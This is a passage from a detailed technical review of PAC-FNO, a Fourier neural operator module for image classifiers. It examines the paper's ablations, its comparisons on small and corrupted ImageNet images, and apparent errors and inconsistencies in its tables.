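| All | 58.9 / 74.5 / 80.2 / 81.5 | 25.4 / 48.2 / 60.1 / 62.8 |

The correction doesn't change the ranking. If the filtered versions alone had been tested at the printed sizes, the full module's comparable accuracies would be 63.2%, 76.2% and 80.7%, and it would lead the low-pass version by even more at 32 and 64 pixels.

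At 224 pixels, keeping all frequencies instead of only low ones adds 2.5 points on clean images and 8.4 on foggy ones. The larger gain in fog fits Yin and colleagues' finding that fog mainly disturbs low frequencies, which leaves fine edges usable.

The high-pass version's poor accuracy in fog is harder to explain. Jeon and colleagues expected it to do well there and attribute the failure to its low accuracy on clean images. But it also keeps a smaller share of its clean accuracy in fog, 67% compared with 77% for the full module. In Yin and colleagues' tests, a high-pass filter improved accuracy in fog. Their filter removed only the very lowest frequencies, so a different cutoff could explain the difference, but Jeon and colleagues don't report the cutoff they used.

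The low-pass version loses 5.4 points on 28-pixel images, even though these contain no waves above 14 cycles and a filter with a higher cutoff would leave them unchanged. Either the cutoff is below 14 cycles, or the filter lowers accuracy indirectly, by changing what the module and backbone learn from larger images.

### Parallel or serial blocks?

Eight blocks are more accurate when arranged as four parallel branches of two than as a single chain. With ConvNeXt-Tiny at 224 pixels, the parallel version reaches 81.5% on clean images and 62.8% on foggy ones, while the serial version reaches 79.1% and 48.0%. The serial version is less accurate on foggy images than an unchanged ConvNeXt-Tiny, which reaches 58.4%.

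Jeon and colleagues attribute the difference to the frequencies the blocks capture. In their plots, the output of the first serial block is concentrated at low frequencies, while some of the parallel blocks also respond strongly to high ones. This fits the result, but the plots alone don't show that these responses cause the higher accuracy.

The depth of the chain is another possible explanation. In the serial version, all information passes through eight nonlinear functions in a row, with only three channels between them. If one block removes part of the image, no later block can recover it. The parallel version has only two blocks in each branch, and information lost in one branch can survive in another. The experiment may therefore mainly show that long three-channel chains work badly.

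A second experiment, with ResNet-18 on clean images, varies the number of branches and blocks separately. The table gives top-1 accuracy in per cent.

| Branches × blocks per branch | 32 px | 64 px | 128 px | 224 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No module, resize-and-feed | 22.1 | 50.5 | 65.5 | 69.8 |
| 1 × 1 | 46.5 | 62.0 | 68.7 | 70.0 |
| 2 × 1 | 47.7 | 62.8 | 69.1 | 70.2 |
| 4 × 1 | 45.9 | 62.2 | 68.8 | 70.1 |
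| 2 × 2 | 44.9 | 61.5 | 68.5 | 69.7 |
| 2 × 4 | 45.2 | 61.5 | 68.5 | 69.7 |

The paper's text gives the largest setting as four, but the legend of its chart gives three.

A single block, together with the two-stage training, provides 24.4 of the 25.6 points gained at 32 pixels. A second branch adds only 1.3 points there and 0.2 at 224 pixels, and more branches reduce accuracy. With 50,000 test images, each accuracy has a sampling error of about 0.2 points, and Jeon and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training runs. Parallel branches may matter more for corrupted images, but this experiment doesn't include corrupted images.

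The paper's main results use the best configuration in this table, so the selection may have made them slightly better than they would be on new images.

### Are both training stages necessary?

For ResNet-18, Jeon and colleagues also train with each stage alone. With only the first stage, accuracy falls on small images because the network has never trained on them. With only the second stage, the network is more accurate on small images, but its accuracy peaks at intermediate sizes and is much lower at the target resolution.

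This supports training the module and backbone together before freezing the backbone. If the second-stage-only version also used a frozen backbone and a very low learning rate, its randomly initialized module had little chance to adapt. The experiment can't show that two stages are better than one well-designed stage, because it doesn't include the most obvious alternative, training the module and backbone together on all four sizes from the start.

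The choice of training sizes matters too. The next table compares ResNet-18 with PAC-FNO after training at four resolutions and at only two.

| Tested at | Trained at 32, 64, 128 and 224 px, % | Trained at 32 and 224 px, % | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 px | 47.7 | 53.0 | −5.3 |
| 48 px | 57.8 | 55.5 | +2.3 |
| 64 px | 62.8 | 59.3 | +3.5 |
| 96 px | 67.1 | 64.1 | +3.0 |
| 128 px | 69.1 | 66.4 | +2.7 |
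| 160 px | 70.0 | 68.0 | +2.0 |
| 192 px | 70.0 | 69.0 | +1.0 |
| 224 px | 70.2 | 69.3 | +0.9 |

Accuracy changes smoothly between the training sizes, even across the wide gap from 32 to 224 pixels. Training at only two sizes raises accuracy by 5.3 points at 32 pixels but lowers it at every other size. The shared filter may explain this, since the weights that process a 32-pixel image also process the coarse structure of every larger one. With fewer other sizes in training, these weights can fit 32-pixel images more closely. Small images may also have made up a larger share of the training data.

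## What do the PAC-FNO experiments show?

Jeon and colleagues tested PAC-FNO on ImageNet-1k with four backbones (ResNet-18, Inception-V3, ViT-B16 and ConvNeXt-Tiny). With ConvNeXt-Tiny, they also used five specialised datasets of cars, pets, flowers, aircraft and food, which range from 1,020 training images (flowers) to 75,750 (food). They trained on images at 32, 64 and 128 pixels and at the target resolution, then tested at those sizes and at 28, 56 and 112 pixels. They also tested ConvNeXt-Tiny on 19 types of corruption, four at all seven sizes and the other 15 at the four training sizes.

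The experiments compare PAC-FNO with resize-and-feed, super-resolution, a fine-tuned backbone with no added module, and three other Fourier modules (the standard FNO, the U-shaped network and the adaptive AFNO).

The results are good evidence that a classifier can learn to handle small images while losing little accuracy on full-size images. They are weaker evidence that the Fourier module is responsible, because the fine-tuned baseline behaves differently from one table to the next.

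### Seen and unseen sizes

The main comparison uses ConvNeXt-Tiny and clean ImageNet images. The table gives top-1 accuracy in per cent, and asterisks mark image sizes that were not in the training data.

| Image size, px | Resize-and-feed | Fine-tuning | PAC-FNO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28* | 27.5 | 40.2 | 58.9 |
| 32 | 34.5 | 62.3 | 63.2 |
| 56* | 60.7 | 65.8 | 74.5 |
| 64 | 64.9 | 76.0 | 76.2 |
| 112* | 75.0 | 76.4 | 80.2 |
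| 128 | 77.3 | 80.7 | 80.7 |
| 224 | 82.5 | 81.8 | 81.5 |

PAC-FNO and fine-tuning nearly tie at the training sizes, but PAC-FNO leads by 18.7, 8.7 and 3.8 points at the unseen sizes in between. Taken at face value, the module improves on fine-tuning almost only at sizes the network wasn't trained on.

However, the fine-tuned network's results are hard to believe. Its accuracy falls by 22.1 points between 32 and 28 pixels, while PAC-FNO loses 4.3 points and the unchanged network loses 7.0. Yet images of these two sizes look almost alike once enlarged to 224 pixels, since a 32-pixel image holds detail of up to 16 cycles across its width and a 28-pixel image up to 14. The amount of detail changes far more between 32 and 56 pixels, but the fine-tuned network gains only 3.5 points there.

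The same steps don't appear on corrupted images. They should have appeared there if the network had learned the traces that one particular enlargement leaves in an image and failed when those traces changed. The next table gives PAC-FNO's lead over fine-tuning in percentage points.

| Test images | 28* | 32 | 56* | 64 | 112* | 128 | 224 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | +18.7 | +0.9 | +8.7 | +0.2 | +3.8 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
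| Brightness | +9.1 | +7.6 | +2.4 | +1.7 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −1.0 |
| Spatter | +7.6 | +6.2 | +2.0 | +1.6 | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Fog | +2.2 | +2.2 | +0.7 | +0.3 | −0.9 | −0.8 | −0.2 |

On corrupted images, the lead shrinks steadily as the images get larger, and whether a size was in the training data makes no visible difference.

The accuracies in the tables also conflict. The fine-tuned network classifies 40.2% of clean 28-pixel images correctly but 42.8% of brightened ones. Brightening lowers its accuracy by 13.4 points at 32 pixels, but at 56 pixels its accuracy is 65.8% on both clean and brightened images. For PAC-FNO, brightening lowers accuracy by 6.3 to 7.0 points at every size. Either the clean and corrupted results come from two different fine-tuned networks, or some of the clean values are wrong.

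One possible explanation is that the clean fine-tuning values were shifted by one column. If each value belonged to the next larger size, the row would stay within 6 points of the unchanged network's row, with no sudden changes between sizes. But scores would then be higher on brightened images than on clean ones at 32, 56 and 64 pixels, so this correction alone doesn't reconcile the tables.

It is also unclear how closely the two methods' training matched. Jeon and colleagues describe the baseline only as fine-tuning the classifier "with the resized images". They seem to use the same list of training sizes for all methods, but they don't give the baseline's learning rate or number of passes, or say whether it is one network or a separate one for each size. They do say that the other Fourier modules went through the same two training stages as PAC-FNO.

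The results on corrupted images therefore suggest that PAC-FNO has a more modest advantage over fine-tuning, of roughly 2 to 9 points at around 30 pixels, up to about 2 points at around 60, and none above 100.

The ResNet-18 experiment in which PAC-FNO was trained at only 32 and 224 pixels is a cleaner test of unseen sizes. PAC-FNO was still 8.8 points better than resize-and-feed at 64 pixels, but less than a point better at 128. Jeon and colleagues didn't fine-tune a plain ResNet-18 on the same two sizes, so we can't tell from this experiment whether PAC-FNO generalises better than an ordinary network would.

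The test on unseen sizes is also mild. Those sizes are all close to training sizes, and the network has trained on full-resolution images, so the test isn't zero-shot in Subedi and Tewari's sense. Sakarvadia and colleagues found growing errors in Fourier operators on new grids, but their finding doesn't contradict these results because a PAC-FNO system always classifies a full-size array.

### A baseline that sometimes fails to train

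The fine-tuned baseline is inconsistent across backbones and datasets too. Since 32 pixels was a training size, fine-tuning should help there every time.

| Top-1 accuracy at 32 px, % | Unchanged | Fine-tuned | PAC-FNO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 22.1 | 2.2 | 47.7 |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 22.0 | 47.2 | 54.9 |
| ViT-B16, ImageNet | 47.4 | 48.5 | 52.1 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, ImageNet | 34.5 | 62.3 | 63.2 |
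| ConvNeXt-Tiny, pets | 36.4 | 41.1 | 77.3 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, flowers | 47.6 | 51.1 | 78.0 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, aircraft | 2.8 | 16.2 | 45.1 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, food | 48.1 | 54.1 | 77.8 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, cars | 22.5 | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Fine-tuning raises accuracy by 44 points on cars and by 1 point for ViT-B16, but it nearly destroys ResNet-18's accuracy. Even at 224 pixels, ResNet-18 drops from 69.8% to 65.0%, so its training evidently went wrong. When Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on five image sizes, its accuracy at 224 pixels rose by 2.1 points. Their method feeds in each image at its own size, but the result shows that training on small images need not harm this architecture.

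On cars, the jump between 28 and 32 pixels is even larger than on ImageNet. The fine-tuned network scores 12.3% at 28 pixels, worse than the unchanged network, and 66.5% at 32.

These problems affect the paper's most striking gains. On 28×28-pixel pictures of pets, PAC-FNO reaches 73.4% accuracy and fine-tuning reaches 32.6%. PAC-FNO's result is impressive in itself, because pictures this small are often enough for it to tell 37 breeds of cat and dog apart. The 41-point gap is less informative, because fine-tuning barely improved on the unchanged network's 29.4%. That suggests that the baseline learned little from the small images, but not that a plain network can't learn from them.

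PAC-FNO improves accuracy on small images and changes it slightly at full size. On full-size ImageNet images, it is 0.4 points more accurate than the unchanged network with ResNet-18 and 1.1 points more accurate with Inception-V3, but 1.0 point less accurate with ConvNeXt-Tiny and 1.5 points less accurate with ViT-B16. It loses 2.0 points on pets and gains 2.0 points on cars.

For ConvNeXt-Tiny, this is a worthwhile trade-off for users who often receive very small images. The module improves accuracy by 28.7 points at 32 pixels, so it raises average accuracy if more than about 3% of images are that small and the rest are full-size. At 128 pixels, the gain is only 3.4 points, so more than 23% of images would have to be that size.

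### Other Fourier modules

On each backbone, at least one of the simpler Fourier modules scores within a point of PAC-FNO or beats it at 32 pixels. No single competing method comes second everywhere.

| Module, top-1 accuracy at 32 px, % | ResNet-18 | Inception-V3 | ViT-B16 | ConvNeXt-Tiny | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FNO | 45.2 | 54.0 | 46.6 | 48.9 | 48.7 |
| U-shaped | 45.3 | 48.1 | 50.6 | 62.9 | 51.7 |
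| AFNO | 49.5 | 39.6 | 59.5 | 53.5 | 50.5 |
| PAC-FNO | 47.7 | 54.9 | 52.1 | 63.2 | 54.5 |

PAC-FNO's advantage is that it is never far from the best method, except on ViT-B16. On that model, AFNO scores higher at every reduced size, by 8.3 points at 28 pixels, 7.4 at 32, 3.3 at 56, 2.5 at 64, 0.6 at 112 and 0.3 at 128. The two are nearly equal at full size. Jeon and colleagues do not explain this exception. Their ViT-B16 module has only two blocks, compared with eight for ConvNeXt-Tiny, but ResNet-18 and Inception-V3 also did best with two.

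On the specialised datasets, PAC-FNO wins by much wider margins on small images. On pets at 32 pixels, it reaches 77.3% accuracy, compared with 54.0% for FNO, 33.3% for AFNO and 15.7% for the U-shaped network. Jeon and colleagues attribute its lead to retaining the fine detail that distinguishes similar classes, which standard FNO blocks discard.

The results fit this explanation badly. A 32-pixel image has no waves above 16 cycles, so fine detail can matter only in larger images, where PAC-FNO's advantage disappears. At 224 pixels, FNO is more accurate than PAC-FNO on three of the five datasets: flowers (96.6% against 94.4%), cars (93.9% against 93.5%) and food (90.8% against 90.4%). FNO's second path, which mixes colours pixel by pixel, keeps fine detail, so removing high frequencies from the other path may do little harm.

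The wide margins more likely come from poor training of the other modules. On flowers, all three score between 30% and 34% at 32 pixels, although they were trained at that size and the unchanged classifier reaches 47.6%. A module trained on small images shouldn't make them harder to classify. Jeon and colleagues list the best settings for PAC-FNO on every dataset, including the number of blocks and the learning rates, but none for the other modules. On cars, where AFNO was evidently trained well, it comes within 2.2 points of PAC-FNO at 32 pixels.

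With ViT on the pets dataset, PAC-FNO reaches 40.3% accuracy at 28 pixels, and FNO reaches 26.3%. The table of these results omits AFNO, the module that did best with ViT on ImageNet, as well as fine-tuning and resize-and-feed.

### Corrupted images at full size

Neither training stage includes images with added corruptions, so the ImageNet-C tests measure how well the networks handle corruptions they weren't trained on. Jeon and colleagues don't state which of the five severity levels they used, but it was probably either a moderate level or an average over all five. Their unchanged ConvNeXt-Tiny averages 51.2% accuracy over the 15 standard corruptions at 224 pixels, whereas Gao and colleagues measured 39.3% for a ConvNeXt-Tiny at the highest severity.

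The table shows how much each method changed accuracy at 224 pixels for six of the corruptions.

| Corruption | Unchanged, % | Fine-tuning, points | PAC-FNO, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 43.2 | +12.7 | +13.0 |
| Gaussian blur | 46.9 | +11.5 | +12.5 |
| Fog | 58.4 | +4.6 | +4.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 47.9 | +3.6 | +4.4 |
| JPEG | 62.4 | +3.1 | +0.6 |
| Snow | 49.6 | +2.9 | −0.2 |

The gains are largest for blur, probably because of the training images. A small image enlarged to 224 pixels looks blurred, so a network trained on such images has already seen something close to defocus. Tian and colleagues fed small images to their small transformer without enlarging them, which adds no blur, and multi-resolution training lowered its mean corruption error by only 1.3 points.

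The PAC-FNO module itself seems to contribute little at full size, since fine-tuning produces nearly the same pattern. Averaged over the 15 corruptions in the appendix, the unchanged network scores 49.1%, PAC-FNO 53.3% and fine-tuning 54.5%. Fine-tuning scores higher than PAC-FNO on nine of the 15, while PAC-FNO does better on the noise types, defocus and Gaussian blur.

### Fog on small images

At 32 pixels, where the problem is worst, PAC-FNO raises accuracy in fog from 10.8% to 30.4%, compared with 28.2% for fine-tuning and 29.7% for the U-shaped network. From 112 pixels upwards, fine-tuning is slightly more accurate than PAC-FNO, by 0.9 points at 112, 0.8 at 128 and 0.2 at 224.

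PAC-FNO leads fine-tuning by 2.2 points in fog at 32 pixels. In the main text of the paper, Jeon and colleagues give this lead as 7.6 points (43.2% against 35.6%), but those two values are for spatter at 28 pixels.

PAC-FNO reduces the harm from low resolution and from fog, but the two still make each other worse. In fog at 224 pixels, it keeps 77% of its clean accuracy. If it kept the same share at 32 pixels, it would classify 48.7% of foggy images correctly, 18 points more than it does. The fine-tuned network has the same problem. It classifies 28.2% correctly, compared with the 48.0% expected from the same calculation. This is unsurprising, because training varied only the resolution and so gave neither network a chance to learn what fog looks like without fine edges.

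### Can the appendix's small-image results be trusted?

The appendix shows that PAC-FNO performs far better than fine-tuning on small images with the other 15 corruptions. The next table averages the results for 14 of them, leaving out pixelation because the 81.0% reported for the unchanged network at 64 pixels is impossible.

| Average top-1 accuracy, % | 32 px | 64 px | 128 px | 224 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|
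| Resize-and-feed | 10.2 | 35.1 | 53.0 | 48.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 10.8 | 37.3 | 57.0 | 54.3 |
| U-shaped | 44.3 | 51.4 | 52.1 | 49.6 |
| PAC-FNO | 48.1 | 55.0 | 55.5 | 53.2 |

The 37-point lead at 32 pixels is due to the failure of the fine-tuned baseline, which improves on the unchanged network by only 0.6 points at that resolution in this appendix table. In the paper's main text, fine-tuning improves on the unchanged network by 17 to 21 points for each of the four corruptions and by 28 points on clean images. The appendix values are very unlikely to come from the same fine-tuned network tested in the same way.

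The pixelation results confirm that something is wrong. Pixelation damages only detail too fine for a 32-pixel image, so pixelated and clean images should be almost equally easy to classify at that size. PAC-FNO scores 62.6% on pixelated images and 63.2% on clean ones, and the difference is 0.3 points for FNO and AFNO. But the unchanged network falls from 34.5% to 14.5%, and the fine-tuned one from 62.3% to 15.1%. The largest gain that Jeon and colleagues report for the appendix results, 47 points for pixelation at 32 pixels, is measured against that 15.1%.

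PAC-FNO's own results make more sense. Under frosted-glass distortion, which shuffles pixels locally, its accuracy is 35.1% at 224 pixels and 54.4% at 32. Shrinking can hide this distortion only if it is already in the image, so the images were almost certainly corrupted before they were shrunk.

The U-shaped network is the only method that beats PAC-FNO on any of these corruptions at 32 pixels. It leads on snow (40.1% against 31.9%), frost (46.0% against 40.3%), low contrast (59.2% against 44.9%) and JPEG (61.1% against 52.3%). These leads look like another mistake. The network's 32-pixel results resemble results for large images, in that frosted glass is the hardest corruption and JPEG the easiest. For the other three Fourier modules, snow is the hardest at 32 pixels and pixelation the easiest. The rank correlation between a module's results at 32 and at 224 pixels is 0.71 for the U-shaped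 network and 0.18 for PAC-FNO. The U-shaped network is also the only method that is more accurate on snow at 32 pixels than at 64. Its whole 32-pixel column is probably unreliable, including the results for the many corruptions on which it loses.

### Other errors in the tables

PAC-FNO's reported accuracies for brightness and saturation are identical at the four training sizes (56.5%, 69.8%, 74.1% and 74.7%) but differ at 28, 56 and 112 pixels. Someone probably copied the brightness values into the saturation row, because the brightness values rise smoothly with size while the saturation values jump by 12.3 points between 28 and 32 pixels. If so, the printed 14.8-point lead over fine-tuning for saturation at 32 pixels is unreliable. The lead is 8.6 points at 28 pixels, where the saturation value seems genuine.

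Two tables report different clean accuracies for PAC-FNO on ConvNeXt-Tiny. The main table gives 74.5% at 56 pixels and 81.5% at 224, while the comparison with super-resolution gives 77.6% and 81.8%. The main table is more likely to be right, because its values match the relative accuracy of 91.4% that the appendix lists for 56 pixels, and 77.6% would mean that accuracy is higher at 56 pixels than at 64. The higher figures favour PAC-FNO in the comparison with OSRT, but with the main table's figure it would still lead the tuned version of OSRT by 3.3 points at 56 pixels.

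Jeon and colleagues claim in the abstract that PAC-FNO improves existing models' performance on images of various resolutions "by up to 77.1%", but they don't explain this number. It can't be a gain in percentage points over the unchanged classifier, because the largest such gain in the resolution tables is 55.7, for cars at 28 pixels. It would be too low as a relative gain over the same baseline, since accuracy on 32-pixel aircraft rises from 2.8% to 45.1%, about sixteenfold.

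Most of these mistakes are small, and not all of them favour PAC-FNO. But because of them and the erratic baseline, a single table cell is poor evidence unless results at neighbouring sizes or in a related table support it. The paper also reports no variation between training runs, so its many differences of less than a point may not be repeatable.

### Which comparisons are missing?

The most useful additional experiment would train a ConvNeXt-Tiny without any module through the same two stages on the same images, with its own learning rates. Differences from PAC-FNO would then be due to the module. The existing baseline is closest to this control on clean images at the seen sizes, where the module adds at most 0.9 points.

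The PAC-FNO experiments also leave out multi-resolution methods. By 2023, Resolution Switchable Networks and ResFormer had shown that one network without a Fourier module can work at many image sizes. Their published accuracies were measured on small images fed in at their own size and aren't directly comparable with PAC-FNO's, so ranking the three methods would require testing them in the same experiment.

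The corruption experiments don't compare PAC-FNO with data augmentation methods such as AugMix and DeepAugment. PAC-FNO improves accuracy on corrupted full-size images by an average of 4 points, which these methods could well match or exceed. They could also be combined with PAC-FNO, since its design doesn't prevent training on altered images.

A third group of models, which includes URIE, restores images to improve recognition. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023) pursue the same goal in *Visual Recognition-Driven Image Restoration for Multiple Degradation with Intrinsic Semantics Recovery* and criticise earlier restoration work for optimising visual quality instead of recognition. That criticism applies to all three super-resolution models in the PAC-FNO comparison.

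Jeon and colleagues leave images that have several corruptions at once to future work. Their example is a low-resolution surveillance camera whose images have both motion blur and fog.

### Has anyone confirmed or extended the results?

PAC-FNO appears not to have been independently replicated as of October 2026. A replication should be feasible because Jeon and colleagues included their source code and some trained networks in the paper's supplementary material. Rerunning the fine-tuned ConvNeXt-Tiny on 28-pixel images would settle whether the large lead at unseen sizes is real.

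PAC-FNO has had little visible influence on image classification. *Learning PDE Solvers with Physics and Data* (2026), a survey of networks that solve physical equations, lists it among its references. *NOIR* (2026) describes neural operators as "sparsely explored" in medical imaging and criticises existing Fourier-based methods for aliasing errors on high-frequency features.

*PACE-FNO* (2026) is a separate method from PAC-FNO, despite the similar name. It also processes an image before a classifier receives it, but it aims to convert the image to a standard form. One test uses Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images in which staining differs between hospitals. On images from a hospital left out of training, the method raised a convolutional network's accuracy from 76.1% to 80.2%, and an additional step at test time raised it to 84.0%. The results varied between training runs by 12 to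 15 points (one standard deviation), so three runs are too few to establish a gain of 4 points. With a Fourier-based classifier, accuracy rose from 71.0% to 75.3% and then to 83.3%, with a spread of 2 to 6 points. These results are mildly encouraging for putting a correcting module in front of a classifier, but staining differences are a much narrower problem than the corruptions in ImageNet-C.

*Adaptive Resolution Residual Networks* (2024) uses a stricter test of resolution changes than PAC-FNO does, training each network at a single resolution and evaluating it at a range of others. The networks are built from ordinary fixed-resolution layers. The paper reports that they are highly robust across resolutions and that adapting to the input's resolution greatly reduces computation. PAC-FNO does not reduce computation in this way, and it loses accuracy on small images when trained only at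 the target resolution.
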